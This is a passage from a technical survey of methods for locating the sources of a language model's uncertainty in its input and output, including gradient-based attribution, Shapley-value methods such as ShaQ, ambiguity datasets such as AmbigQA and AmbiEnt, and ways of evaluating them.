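The gradient of the entropy H with respect to an input word is the sum, over all tokens, of ∂H/∂z_j times the word's effect on the logit z_j. If every ∂H/∂z_j is zero, the gradient is zero, however strongly the word affects the logits. For example, a model asked "In which year did President Bush take office?" might split its probability evenly between 1989 and 2001. If each year is a single token, the uncertainty is one bit, but the gradient is zero for "Bush" and every other word. Tokens with almost no probability barely change this, so the problem arises whenever a model is evenly divided between a few answers.

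With two possible answers, the gradient is largest when the probabilities are about 82% and 18%. It shrinks towards zero as the model approaches certainty or an even split. A small gradient can therefore mean that a word has little effect, that the model is nearly certain, or that it is as uncertain as possible.

Limited numerical precision makes the problem worse because a tiny gradient can be computed as zero. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) includes the case of two logits that differ by 0.00000001. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the computed entropy is accurate, but the gradient comes out as exactly zero.

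Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that vanishing gradients in image classifiers produced maps of scattered pixels that were hard to interpret. They blame the small size of the uncertainty estimates. Their solution resembles Dong and colleagues' redistribution. It divides the entropy among the possible classes and passes each class's share back to the logits in fractions that sum to one. The fractions come from the gradients of the softmax function, rescaled so that none becomes extremely small. The method then uses gradients to trace the logits' shares back to the pixels. If two classes each have a probability of 50%, each receives half a bit of entropy, even though the gradient of the entropy is zero at that point.

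### Comparing the input with another one

The problem also disappears if one compares the entropy at two different inputs and doesn't rely on the slope at one of them. Integrated gradients does this by moving gradually from a reference input x⁰ to the actual input x and adding up the gradients along the way. The score of input number i is

(x_i − x_i⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂H(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂x_i dα,

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. The scores sum to H(x) − H(x⁰), the whole difference in entropy. Even if the gradient is zero at the end of the path, the slopes before it still count.

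In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) applied this formula to the entropy of image classifiers. When a model struggled to tell whether a photograph showed a dog or a cat, the pixels that raised the entropy were on a leash and a human hand. But in systematic tests, the plain method generally did poorly. One reason is that the usual reference is a black image, so black pixels in the photograph match it and score zero whether or not they matter. Another is that the path runs through half-faded images unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Perez and colleagues got better results by generating a reference that resembled the original image but left the classifier almost certain, and by keeping the path within realistic images.

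Choosing a reference is at least as hard for text. Suppose the reference for the Bush question is the version with "George W. Bush", which has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and that blank tokens make the two versions equally long. The scores then sum to 0.531 bits, the amount that clarifying the name removed. But the formula multiplies by the difference between the versions, so every word they share scores zero, and the choice of reference determines in advance which words can be identified as a source of uncertainty. A blank reference avoids this, but the model's answers to a blank question might have an entropy of 5 bits. The scores would then sum to −4 bits, and they would mostly show how the words narrow down the answer, not which of them is vague.

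Integrated gradients takes a moderate amount of computation, since 20 steps along the path are often enough, but it requires access to the model's internals. Deleting or replacing a word and measuring the entropy again requires only the ability to run the model. This compares two entropies directly, so an even split causes no difficulty, but each word must be tested separately. With ten sampled answers per version, a 30-word question takes 310 answers instead of 10. Wang and colleagues note that such methods often need thousands of runs for images. Dong and colleagues used their noise test only for evaluation because its running time grows with the length of the input.

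Deleting words can also leave a sentence that no user would write, and the model may become uncertain because the text is odd. Replacing a word with a plausible alternative reduces this problem, but the result then depends on the alternative chosen. Lee and colleagues replace ambiguous phrases with clarifications and use Shapley values to handle phrases that jointly cause uncertainty.

### Locating uncertainty in what the model writes

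Most recent methods find the uncertain places in the text the model generates, which may be the answer or the reasoning that leads to it. They don't trace the uncertainty all the way back to the question.

*SpanUQ*, the probe that scores claims such as a date, reads the hidden states of the answer's tokens and produces no output for the words of the question. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 293,000 spans from answers to 20,000 prompts. It both finds the spans and scores them, and it has some 25 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the size of the main model they tested. Once trained, it needs no repeated sampling, so it is 10 to 20 times faster than methods that compare several answers. In a 40-layer model, the information it uses was strongest in layers 20 to 26.

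Other methods examine the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for "forking tokens", where choosing a different token leads to a very different outcome. They found many across seven tasks, including cases where the model wrote a space instead of a colon. A forking token shows where the outcome could have changed, but the reason may lie much earlier, in the question or in the model's knowledge. Finding one also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to regenerate the rest of the text many times from each position.

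*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs less computation. It adds a little noise to the embeddings of the question and the whole response, then measures how much the probability of each generated token changes. This separates uncertainty about the reasoning from uncertainty about which wording to use. In one puzzle about football players swapping positions, a model began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well. Noise lowered that probability only slightly, to 0.248. Elsewhere the model wrote that a player was now "left" midfielder, when the correct answer was "right". The probability of "left" was much higher, at 0.773, but noise reduced it to 0.696.

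Wen and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and logic problems that models had got wrong at some step. They used noise chosen to make the response as a whole less probable, and selected the 10% of steps that contained the most sensitive tokens. Depending on the model and subject, these included the first wrong step in 34% to 45% of responses, compared with 13% to 25% when they ranked steps by their highest token entropy. The extra computation took 0.28 seconds for a response that took 12.79 seconds to generate. The method was much weaker on invented facts in biographies, where comparing repeated answers worked better. They also used errors as a proxy for uncertainty in the main test, although a model can be confidently wrong.

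This method adds noise to all the embeddings at once, including those of the question, so the result doesn't show which word of the question matters. Adding noise to one word at a time would show this, but it would amount to the noise test that Dong and colleagues used. It would take as much computation as that test and have the same difficulty telling an uncertain word from an important one.

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) identifies the kind of uncertainty as well as where it occurs in the reasoning. It uses words that express doubt and certainty to construct directions in the model's hidden states for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. It then measures how closely the hidden state at each reasoning token aligns with each direction. Pushing the hidden states along these directions made models hesitate even on simple questions, so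 the directions causally affect behaviour. The method might show that ambiguity becomes prominent halfway through the reasoning, but a person would still have to work out which phrase in the question was ambiguous.

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to tracing uncertainty back to the input. Its method starts from the tokens of the final answer, finds the earlier tokens that received the most attention, and repeats the search from those until it reaches the input. The attention weights need some correction first, because current models favour nearby tokens whatever their meaning, and some give a lot of attention to the marker at the very start of the input. The method therefore reduces these weights and uses only the 16 most sharply focused sets of attention weights for each token. However, it keeps only tokens from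 the reasoning. It then estimates how probable the answer would be if those tokens varied, which produces one confidence score for the answer. The chain is used to make this calculation manageable, and the method assigns no uncertainty to the question.

### Reaching the question

Attribution graphs can trace an answer back to the input. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that many earlier methods count only the prompt's direct influence on each generated sentence. In a chain of reasoning, much of the influence is indirect. Suppose a final answer depends 20% on sentence A of the question and 80% on an intermediate step, and that this step depends 25% on sentence A and 75% on sentence B. The total influence of sentence A is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and that of sentence B is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, all of which would be missed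 by counting only direct influence.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received roughly their fair share of the attribution. With influences obtained by blanking out sentences, the graph raised this proportion from 0.262 to 0.437 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The improvement is large, but more than half of the relevant sentences still received too much or too little attribution.

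These graphs explain why the model produced its answer, not why it was unsure. In the Bush question, blanking out "take office" would make the answer 2001 less probable, so the phrase would receive a high score even though it isn't why the model is unsure between 1989 and 2001. One could build the graph from changes in entropy instead, but would also have to retain the negative influences, which Walker and Ewetz set to zero to keep the calculation stable. The sign matters for uncertainty because some words raise the entropy and others lower it.

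*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also scores the words of a prompt. One of its measures is the entropy at each position in the prompt, given the surrounding words, which is high when many other words could have stood there. This measures uncertainty about which word the user might have written, not about which answer is right. For example, the name in "President Bush" might have low entropy if the surrounding text makes it easy to guess, even when it is unclear which Bush the user means.

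The structure of some tasks makes it possible to infer the faulty part of the input from the uncertain part of the output. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) studied a model that turns requests from network operators into commands for a switch. Each command consists of fixed keywords that identify the operation and parameters, such as a port number, that the operator must supply. If the model is uncertain about a parameter, the request probably lacks that value. For example, one request asked for traffic statistics on "the port serving our core switch uplink" without saying which port. If the model is uncertain about a keyword, the operator may have described the task unclearly.

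On 198 requests with known degrees of ambiguity, the entropy of parameter words rose with the number of missing values. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.54 in most settings and 0.85 when the model also received a template of the command. The correlation between keyword entropy and unclear descriptions was 0.36 to 0.54. Unlike scoring the words in the request, this method can point to something missing from it. But it requires an output with fixed slots, which ordinary conversation lacks. Alsamarneh and Alhussein tested each correlation only on requests without the other kind of ambiguity, so it is unclear how well the two signals would separate the causes in a request that has both.

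## How can uncertainty be divided among several ambiguous phrases?

Clarification experiments show how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the question and how much remains once the question is clear. When a question contains several ambiguous phrases, the uncertainty that comes from the question has to be divided among them. Clarifying each phrase on its own and recording the fall in entropy usually gives amounts that don't add up to that total, because the phrases affect each other.

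### Three ways to score two phrases

The question from Lee and colleagues about whether a man in a suit went into "the bank" to make a deposit has two ambiguous phrases. The man may be a customer or a robber, and the bank may be a financial institution or a riverbank. Suppose that both readings of each phrase are equally likely, that the reading of one phrase has no bearing on the other, and that the model answers yes only if the man is a customer and the bank is a financial institution. One combination in four then gives a yes, and the entropy is

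−(0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75) ≈ 0.811 bits.

Now the user clarifies who the man is but leaves the bank unclear. If he is a robber, the answer is no and the entropy is zero. If he is a customer, the answer depends on the bank and the entropy is 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, so clarifying the man removes 0.311 of the original 0.811 bits. Clarifying only the bank also removes 0.311 bits. These amounts sum to 0.623 bits, but clarifying both phrases removes all 0.811 bits.

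Another approach starts with everything clarified and measures how much uncertainty returns when one phrase becomes unclear again. This is the leave-one-out score:

LOO_k = H(Y | x, C_rest) − H(Y | x, C),

where x is the input, Y the answer, C the clarifications of all the phrases, and C_rest those of every phrase except k. If the user has already clarified the bank, 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, and clarifying the man removes them. Each phrase therefore scores 0.5 bits, and the sum is 1 bit, more than the question contained. The question about whether two switches are in the same position is a more extreme case. Each switch scores 0 bits on its own and 1 bit under leave-one-out, while the true total is 1 bit.

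The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule for sharing a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the players are the phrases and the payoff is the reduction in entropy from clarifying them. When the phrases are clarified one at a time, each is credited with the fall in entropy at its turn. A phrase's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Clarifying "the man" reduces entropy by 0.311 bits if it comes before "the bank" and by 0.5 bits if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.406 bits.

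| Score | The man | The bank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each phrase clarified alone | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.623 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.811 |

The Shapley values always sum to the total because the credits in any one order do. For n phrases, the formula is

φ_k = Σ_A [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {k}) − v(A)],

where A runs over every set of phrases that excludes k, |A| is the number of phrases in the set, and v(A) is the entropy that clarifying them removes. The weight is the proportion of orders in which exactly the phrases in A come before k. With three phrases, a phrase's credit for going first has a weight of 1/3, as does its credit for going last, and its credit for going straight after either one of the others has a weight of 1/6. Leave-one-out uses only the credit for going last.

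The rule also gives equal scores to phrases that always contribute equally, and zero to a phrase that never contributes. No other rule has these properties and also meets the requirement that scores add when games are added. But these properties are conventions about fair division. No single edit to the bank question removes 0.406 bits, and a user who clarifies only one phrase will remove 0.311 bits on average. The score of each phrase on its own may be more useful for deciding what to clarify first.

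### From predictions to entropy

Machine learning researchers already used Shapley values to explain predictions, for example by dividing a credit score among an applicant's income, age and debts. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, applied them to entropy. They show why this matters with an outcome whose average depends only on one variable and whose spread depends only on another. Ordinary Shapley values attribute the prediction entirely to the first variable, even though the second determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

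Watson and colleagues demonstrated their method on a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For one review that left the model unsure, the method highlighted words in the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". This is plausible, but nobody knew the true cause of the uncertainty. In a test with a known cause, they took four tables of data, mostly medical measurements or sensor readings, and added a little noise to one column of each. The method gave the altered columns large scores, some of them negative because a feature can make a prediction more certain than usual.

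The results depend on how the method handles unknown features. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues filled in the unknown features with many possible values, computed the entropy of the model's prediction each time, and averaged the results. This would not work for the bank question, because each fully clarified version has an entropy of zero. The average would be zero whichever phrases are known, so both phrases would score zero. The alternative is to pool the predictions before computing the entropy, so that disagreement between the readings counts as uncertainty. Watson and colleagues also define a score that pools predictions, and Lee and colleagues' method relies on pooling.

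The computation needed for Shapley values also grows quickly with the number of features. With 40 features, there are more than 500 billion sets to consider for each feature, so Watson and colleagues used a sample of them. They acknowledge that the average over sets is harder to interpret than the individual contributions, which each have a clear meaning in bits.

When an answer has several parts, scoring each part separately and adding the scores can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose a user asks, "In which year did President Bush take office, and who was his vice president?" Half of the model's answers are 1989 and Dan Quayle, and half are 2001 and Dick Cheney. The year and the name each have an entropy of 1 bit, but so does the whole answer, because the year determines the name. Adding the separate scores would attribute 2 bits to "Bush".

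Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, deal with this by computing Shapley values at three levels. They score an input's effect on the uncertainty of each part of the output separately, of each part given the parts before it, and of the whole output. The scores for each part given the earlier ones add up to the score for the whole. The difference between the separate scores and the joint score shows how much an input affects the dependence between the parts. In a simulated forecast of four successive values, one input controlled only how strongly the values moved together, not how uncertain each was. It scored exactly zero for each value separately but had a large effect on the joint uncertainty. Koenen and colleagues tested the approach on forecasts of bicycle rentals and electricity use, but not on language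 models, although text is also a sequence of dependent parts.

### How ShaQ works

Lee and colleagues call their method ShaQ, for Shapley-based input uncertainty quantification. It gives four separate jobs to language models:

1. The localizer copies the question and puts tags around the phrases it considers ambiguous.
2. The generator writes up to three readings of each phrase. The instructions require readings that exclude each other and lead to different answers.
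3. The answerer receives the question with one reading of every phrase and produces five short answers. It does this for every combination of readings.
4. The clusterer groups all the answers by meaning.

The localizer can also insert an empty tag where a missing detail would go. For example, "Who won the world cup?" doesn't specify a sport or a year. ShaQ can therefore score some missing details, but only if the localizer detects that something is missing.

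If each phrase has three readings, the number of answers required triples with each added phrase, from 15 for one phrase to 45 for two and 135 for three. Marking only a few phrases keeps this number manageable.

The Shapley formula also needs the entropy when only some of the phrases are clear. ShaQ does not put these partly clarified questions to the model. It computes the probabilities from the answers it already has, a procedure Lee and colleagues call bottom-up marginalization. To find out what the model would answer if the man were a customer and the bank were unclear, ShaQ averages the answers for a customer at a financial institution and a customer at a riverbank:

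P(yes | customer) = ½ P(yes | customer, institution) + ½ P(yes | customer, riverbank) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

This ensures that no phrase receives a negative score. Entropy is concave, so a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average. For example, "always yes" and "always no" each have an entropy of zero, but an equal mixture of the two has an entropy of 1 bit. In ShaQ, the probabilities for a less clarified question are always a mixture of those for more clarified versions. Clarifying one more phrase therefore never raises the average entropy.

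If ShaQ sampled separate answers to each partly clarified question, a contribution could be negative, either by chance or because the model responded to the incomplete question in an unexpected way. Bottom-up marginalization guarantees that no contribution is negative, however the model behaves. ShaQ therefore would not detect it if clarifying a phrase made the model less sure on average.

Another problem is that small samples can inflate a phrase's score. Suppose the localizer wrongly marks a phrase in a clear question, and the model guesses evenly between two years whichever of the three readings it receives. The phrase contributes no uncertainty, so its score should be zero. But the five guesses for each reading often split four to one or five to none, which makes the model look more certain under each reading than it is. The 15 pooled answers are usually closer to an even split. This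 effect alone would give the phrase an average score of about 0.12 bits. ShaQ and any other method that compares pooled answers with small groups of answers can therefore attribute part of a knowledge gap to a phrase.

### The effect of treating phrases as independent

Lee and colleagues argue for Shapley values partly on the grounds that readings depend on each other. If the man is a bank robber, the bank is presumably not a riverbank, so clarifying "the man" also helps clarify "the bank". "The bank" may then seem to contribute less uncertainty than it should. But ShaQ generates the readings of each phrase separately and weights every combination equally, including unlikely ones such as a bank robber walking into a riverbank, which rules out the overlap that motivated the method.

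A short derivation shows why. Let C_k be the clarification of phrase k and C_A the clarifications of some set A of other phrases. The contribution of phrase k after those in A is the mutual information I(Y; C_k | C_A), with the original question held fixed throughout. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(Y, C_A; C_k) = I(C_A; C_k) + I(Y; C_k | C_A).

If the clarifications are independent, C_A says nothing about C_k, so I(C_A; C_k) is zero and

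I(Y; C_k | C_A) = I(Y, C_A; C_k).

The right-hand side is how much the answer and the clarifications in A together reveal about the reading of phrase k. Adding another clarification to A can't reduce this amount, so a phrase contributes most when it is clarified last. Leave-one-out uses this last contribution, while the Shapley value averages it with the phrase's contributions at earlier positions. Under independence, a phrase's leave-one-out score is therefore never lower than its Shapley value, so leave-one-out can overcount, as in the bank example, but not undercount.

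When the readings of two ambiguous phrases depend on each other, leave-one-out can assign zero uncertainty to both. In the question "Who won the last time Washington played the Giants?", Washington may be the Nationals (baseball) or the Commanders (football), and the Giants may be San Francisco's baseball team or New York's football team. Clarifying either name settles the other, since both teams must play the same sport. Suppose the sports are equally likely and the model answers "Washington" for football and "the Giants" for baseball. The total uncertainty is then 1 bit, and clarifying either name removes all of it. Leave-one-out measures how much clarifying a name reduces uncertainty once the other is clear, so both names get zero. The Shapley value averages the reduction over both orders of clarifying the names, so each gets 0.5 bits.

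Half of ShaQ's combinations would instead be impossible games, such as the Commanders against San Francisco. The scores then depend on how the answerer handles these games. If it answers according to Washington's sport, "Washington" receives the whole bit of uncertainty and "the Giants" receives none. If it answers according to the Giants' sport, the scores are reversed.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest a checker that would discard inconsistent combinations. Discarding them need not bring back negative scores, because mutual information is never negative, even for dependent readings, as long as all the weights come from a single joint distribution.

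### Two collections of ambiguous text

Lee and colleagues tested ShaQ on two datasets. One was AmbigQA (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020, *AmbigQA*), which Hou and colleagues also used. It contains 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. If they found several, they rewrote the question to fit each answer, changing as little as possible. In the development and test sets, more than half of the questions had more than one answer.

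Many of the ambiguities are subtle. "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" could refer to Clay Matthews Jr. or Clay Matthews III, both American football players. The release date of the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* could be 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, or 16 November, when it went on general release. In a sample of 100 items, unclear references to events were the most common type, at 39%, followed by unclear properties at 27% and unclear names at 23%. Even people had difficulty finding all the readings. When Min and colleagues compared answer lists that annotators had made separately, the F1 score was only 60.8 out of 100.

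The rewritten questions partly show where an ambiguity is, but an edit can be away from the ambiguous phrase. One query asked how many episodes were in the second season of *Seven Deadly Sins*. The annotators clarified it by adding "not including the OVA episode" at the end, although the unclear part is what counts as an episode.

Some of the labels are also disputable. AmbigQA labels "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because the answers include a peak, a state and a country. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) object that these answers all describe the same place. They count a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under one interpretation. By this criterion, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are not. ShaQ's generator is instructed to avoid interpretations that differ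 only in how detailed the answer is, so ShaQ might correctly give the pine tree question a low score and be penalized for it.

In the other dataset, AmbiEnt, the task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but not if each is married to someone else. Liu, Wu and colleagues collected 1,645 pairs for *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), of which 35.2% are ambiguous in a way that changes the answer. Linguistics students and the researchers wrote a clearer version of the text for each reading.

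They also checked whether these ambiguities explained disagreement between people. Nine crowdworkers judged each ambiguous pair, and their agreement was 0.12, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.67 on the clarified versions. ShaQ makes the same kind of counterfactual comparison for a model.

Writing such clarifications was hard for the language models of the time. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced a correct set for 32% of the examples they tested, while the dataset's own clarifications were correct for about 90%. The models often added a statement that settled the answer without changing the ambiguous wording. ShaQ's generator must also write such clarifications, although Lee and colleagues used a much newer model for AmbiEnt.

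### Detecting ambiguous inputs

Lee and colleagues added up each input's Shapley values and tested how well the sum separated ambiguous inputs from clear ones. They compared it with Hou and colleagues' input clarification ensembling, which measures the uncertainty due to ambiguity in a question as a whole. In the results below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Dataset | Model that answers | Input clarification ensembling | ShaQ |
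|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiEnt | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.554 | 0.777 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.507 | 0.720 |
| AmbiEnt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.513 | 0.765 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-4 | 0.607 | 0.658 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.646 | 0.636 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.648 |

ShaQ has a large lead on AmbiEnt with all three models. On AmbigQA, its lead is small with GPT-4 and the Gemini models, and it has no lead with GPT-5.4 mini. Lee and colleagues sampled AmbigQA with the procedure of Hou and colleagues, who used 200 questions. With a sample of that size, a score near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the differences on AmbigQA could easily be due to chance.

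The AmbiEnt test used 150 pairs, half of them ambiguous. Both sentences were ambiguous in a third of the ambiguous pairs, compared with about 7% of those in the full dataset, so the test overrepresented inputs with several sources of ambiguity, which ShaQ is meant to handle. On the inputs where the localizer marked at least two phrases, ShaQ scored 0.801 with GPT-5.4 mini and input clarification ensembling scored 0.534.

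These scores cannot show whether Shapley values divide the uncertainty well. The values sum to the mutual information between the answer and all the clarifications, and any other way of dividing that total would give the same detection score. Input clarification ensembling estimates the same total, so ShaQ's lead must come from how ShaQ estimates it, including which phrases it marks and which readings it generates.

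The localizer may be responsible for much of the method's ability to detect ambiguity. Its prompt describes the model as an ambiguity detector and includes an instruction to leave clear questions unmarked. An unmarked question has no phrases to clarify, so its score is zero. For AmbigQA, the prompt also lists several types of ambiguity to look for, such as shared names, missing years and answers that have changed over time, and many of these match the types in the dataset. Lee and colleagues do not report how well the localizer detects ambiguity without the later steps. They did test asking a model directly for the probability that an input is ambiguous, which scored 0.508 on AmbiEnt, but that prompt was far shorter and had no worked examples.

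The quality of the clarifications also seems to matter a great deal. Hou and colleagues reported 0.717 on AmbigQA, well above the 0.607 that Lee and colleagues obtained for the same method with GPT-4. Hou and colleagues showed the model that wrote the clarifications the 16 most similar annotated questions as examples, and their answering model gave ten answers per clarification. Lee and colleagues used three fixed examples and five answers. The answering models differed too, so the reason for the gap is uncertain, but the gap is larger than the one between the two methods in any of the AmbigQA tests.

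Lee and colleagues also report that the sum of leave-one-out scores performed at chance (0.490 on AmbiEnt and 0.504 on AmbigQA), and they treat this as evidence for the Shapley approach. This is surprising because, if both methods use the same answers, they can differ only on inputs where the localizer marks several phrases. When it marks one phrase, the leave-one-out score equals the Shapley value, and when it marks none, both are zero. However, the two methods may have used different answers. In the appendix, Lee and colleagues mention a "fresh" leave-one-out run on AmbigQA that needed about 7,900 additional requests to the models. This suggests separate sampling, so the comparison may reflect differences in the answers as well as in the formulas.

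### Evidence about individual phrases

If the localizer marks "the bank" but misses "the man in the suit", ShaQ attributes 0.311 bits to "the bank" and counts the other 0.5 bits as uncertainty that remains after clarification. Those 0.5 bits then look like a gap in the model's knowledge, although the missed phrase causes them. The Shapley values still add up, but only to the total for the phrases that the localizer found.

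Marking a clear phrase as ambiguous is less serious than missing an ambiguous one, because later steps can correct it. The localizer marked the clear name "ten commandments of computer ethics" in an AmbigQA example and "about two weeks" in an AmbiEnt example, but ShaQ gave both phrases low scores. Leave-one-out highlighted both. Lee and colleagues also present cases where two phrases need revising and cases from conversations between doctors and patients. They chose all of these examples as illustrations and did not measure how often ShaQ identified the right phrase.

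Lee and colleagues could not measure this directly because neither dataset marks the ambiguous phrases. However, the AmbiEnt annotations show which sentences in a pair are ambiguous. In two thirds of the ambiguous test pairs, only one sentence is ambiguous. For those pairs, one could count how often the highest-scoring phrase falls in the ambiguous sentence. Choosing a sentence at random would be right half the time. Lee and colleagues used these annotations only to discuss a few selected examples.

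## How can one test whether the right part has been found?

One simple check of a localization method is to have people mark the ambiguous phrase in each question and count how often the method picks the same one. This measures agreement with human readers, which can differ from finding the cause of the model's uncertainty. As the *Jungle Book* and stard10 examples showed, an ambiguous phrase may cause a model no uncertainty, while a clear name may cause a lot. A method that correctly identified the cause in such cases would do badly against the human marks.

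Human and model uncertainty are only weakly related. Lee and colleagues tested whether the semantic entropy of models' answers to unclarified inputs could separate the inputs that annotators called ambiguous from the clear ones. It scored 0.572 on AmbigQA and 0.576 on AmbiEnt, where 0.5 is chance. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared how much people disagreed about the emotion in a text with the entropy of a model's labels for it. The rank correlation was 0.20 to 0.24 for four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.47 for an older model trained specifically for the task. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 for image classifiers, which were confident about some pictures that people disagreed about.

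Models react to some ambiguities. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes how models' probabilities spread out on a statement about a statistical association that could be read as a causal claim. But a small model also misread the word "bug" in a software context while its entropy was low.

### Ambiguity for one particular model

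One response is to judge a method by what Tang and colleagues call model ambiguity. They require each clarification to have a single correct answer that also fits the original question, and they treat two clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer. For example, "Who voiced Kaa in Disney's 1967 animated *The Jungle Book*?" and a reworded question about the snake in the same film count as one clarification. If every correct answer has at least one clarification, these rules pair each answer with exactly one group of equivalent clarifications. One can then list the readings available to a model by listing the answers it can give.

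The CircleClar procedure pairs each answer with a clarified question and accepts the answer only if the model gives it again when asked that question. In the experiments, the model listed its answers six times and answered each clarified question ten times. To be accepted, an answer had to be the most frequent one and appear at least six times.

To evaluate the procedure, Tang and colleagues needed to know which correct answers each model could give. They took clarifications from existing datasets and kept the answers that the model reproduced in at least nine of ten attempts. Many of the AmbigQA annotations were unreliable. For example, annotators labelled "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous and wrote versions of the question that specified different years. But only one version of the software is the latest, and adding an earlier year changes the question. Using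 the annotators' edits to locate ambiguity would mark a clear phrase as ambiguous, so Tang and colleagues prepared a corrected set of 100 questions.

Tang and colleagues scored the recovered sets of answers with F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the corrected questions with GPT-5.4 mini, CircleClar scored 74.1 and an adapted version of input clarification ensembling scored 63.9. With the stronger GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 68.9 and clarification ensembling scored 77.9. The comparison somewhat favours clarification ensembling, because they chose its probability threshold to maximize its score on each dataset. On 1,000 original AmbigQA questions, CircleClar scored 46.6 with GPT-5.4 mini and 49.3 with GPT-5.5, and they attribute these lower scores mainly to errors in the annotations.

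The consistency check is most useful for smaller models, which list more invalid answers. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on average 39.9% of the answers in a single list were valid, compared with 72.8% for CircleClar. The share of known answers found fell only from 80.0% to 73.7%. The check can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently.

Tang and colleagues also tested several existing methods for detecting ambiguity, counting a question as ambiguous only if it had at least two correct answers that the model could give. Most performed close to chance. Good results on human labels are therefore weak evidence that a method detects what is ambiguous for a given model.

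CircleClar counts the readings of a question that a model can answer, but doesn't identify which words allow those readings. In the question about Washington and the Giants, specifying either team leads to the same answer, so the two clarifications count as equivalent even though they change different phrases. The formal conditions also don't require a clarification to resemble the original question. "Who played Black Widow in *The Avengers*?" could count as a clarification of the question about the snake, because Scarlett Johansson is a correct answer to both. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this loophole but say that it does not arise in practice, because the model writes each clarification from the original question. A test of localization needs the stricter condition that the clarification change only the phrase being tested.

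### Agreement and validity

Human marks become less important if one tests an attribution by changing the input and observing the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for such a test. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. They apply this to the score a model gives an output token, but it works equally well for entropy:

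|ΔH − ΔĤ| ≤ ξ,

where ΔH is the measured change in entropy, ΔĤ is the change that the attribution predicts, and ξ is the largest acceptable error.

Suppose a method attributes 0.5 bits to "Bush" in the question about when President Bush took office, and completing the name reduces the entropy by 0.531 bits. The error is 0.031 bits, so the method passes if the tolerance is 0.1 bits. A plain gradient would fail because it is zero when the model is evenly divided between the two years, and so predicts no change.

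Whether a score matches the measured change depends on which change it is supposed to predict. In the example of the man and the bank, a phrase's Shapley value is exactly right as an average over the two orders in which the user could clarify the phrases, but it is off by about 0.09 bits in each order. A test therefore has to specify which change the score should predict and how much error is allowed.

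Lee and colleagues ran a rougher test of this kind on AmbigQA questions with high uncertainty scores. A language model played the user and revised each question after getting feedback on its uncertainty. With ShaQ's scores for individual phrases, average entropy fell from about 0.375 to 0.337, and the revisions changed 5.5 words on average. With a single score from input clarification ensembling, entropy rose to 0.439, with 6.8 words changed. However, a single semantic entropy score did almost as well as ShaQ, reducing entropy to 0.342 with 6.5 words changed. The test set was also small, since the reported averages are consistent with only 33 questions. A stricter test would include feedback that highlights random phrases, to separate the benefit of finding the right phrase from the benefit of highlighting any phrase. It would also check the meaning of each revision, because switching to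 an easier question also reduces entropy.

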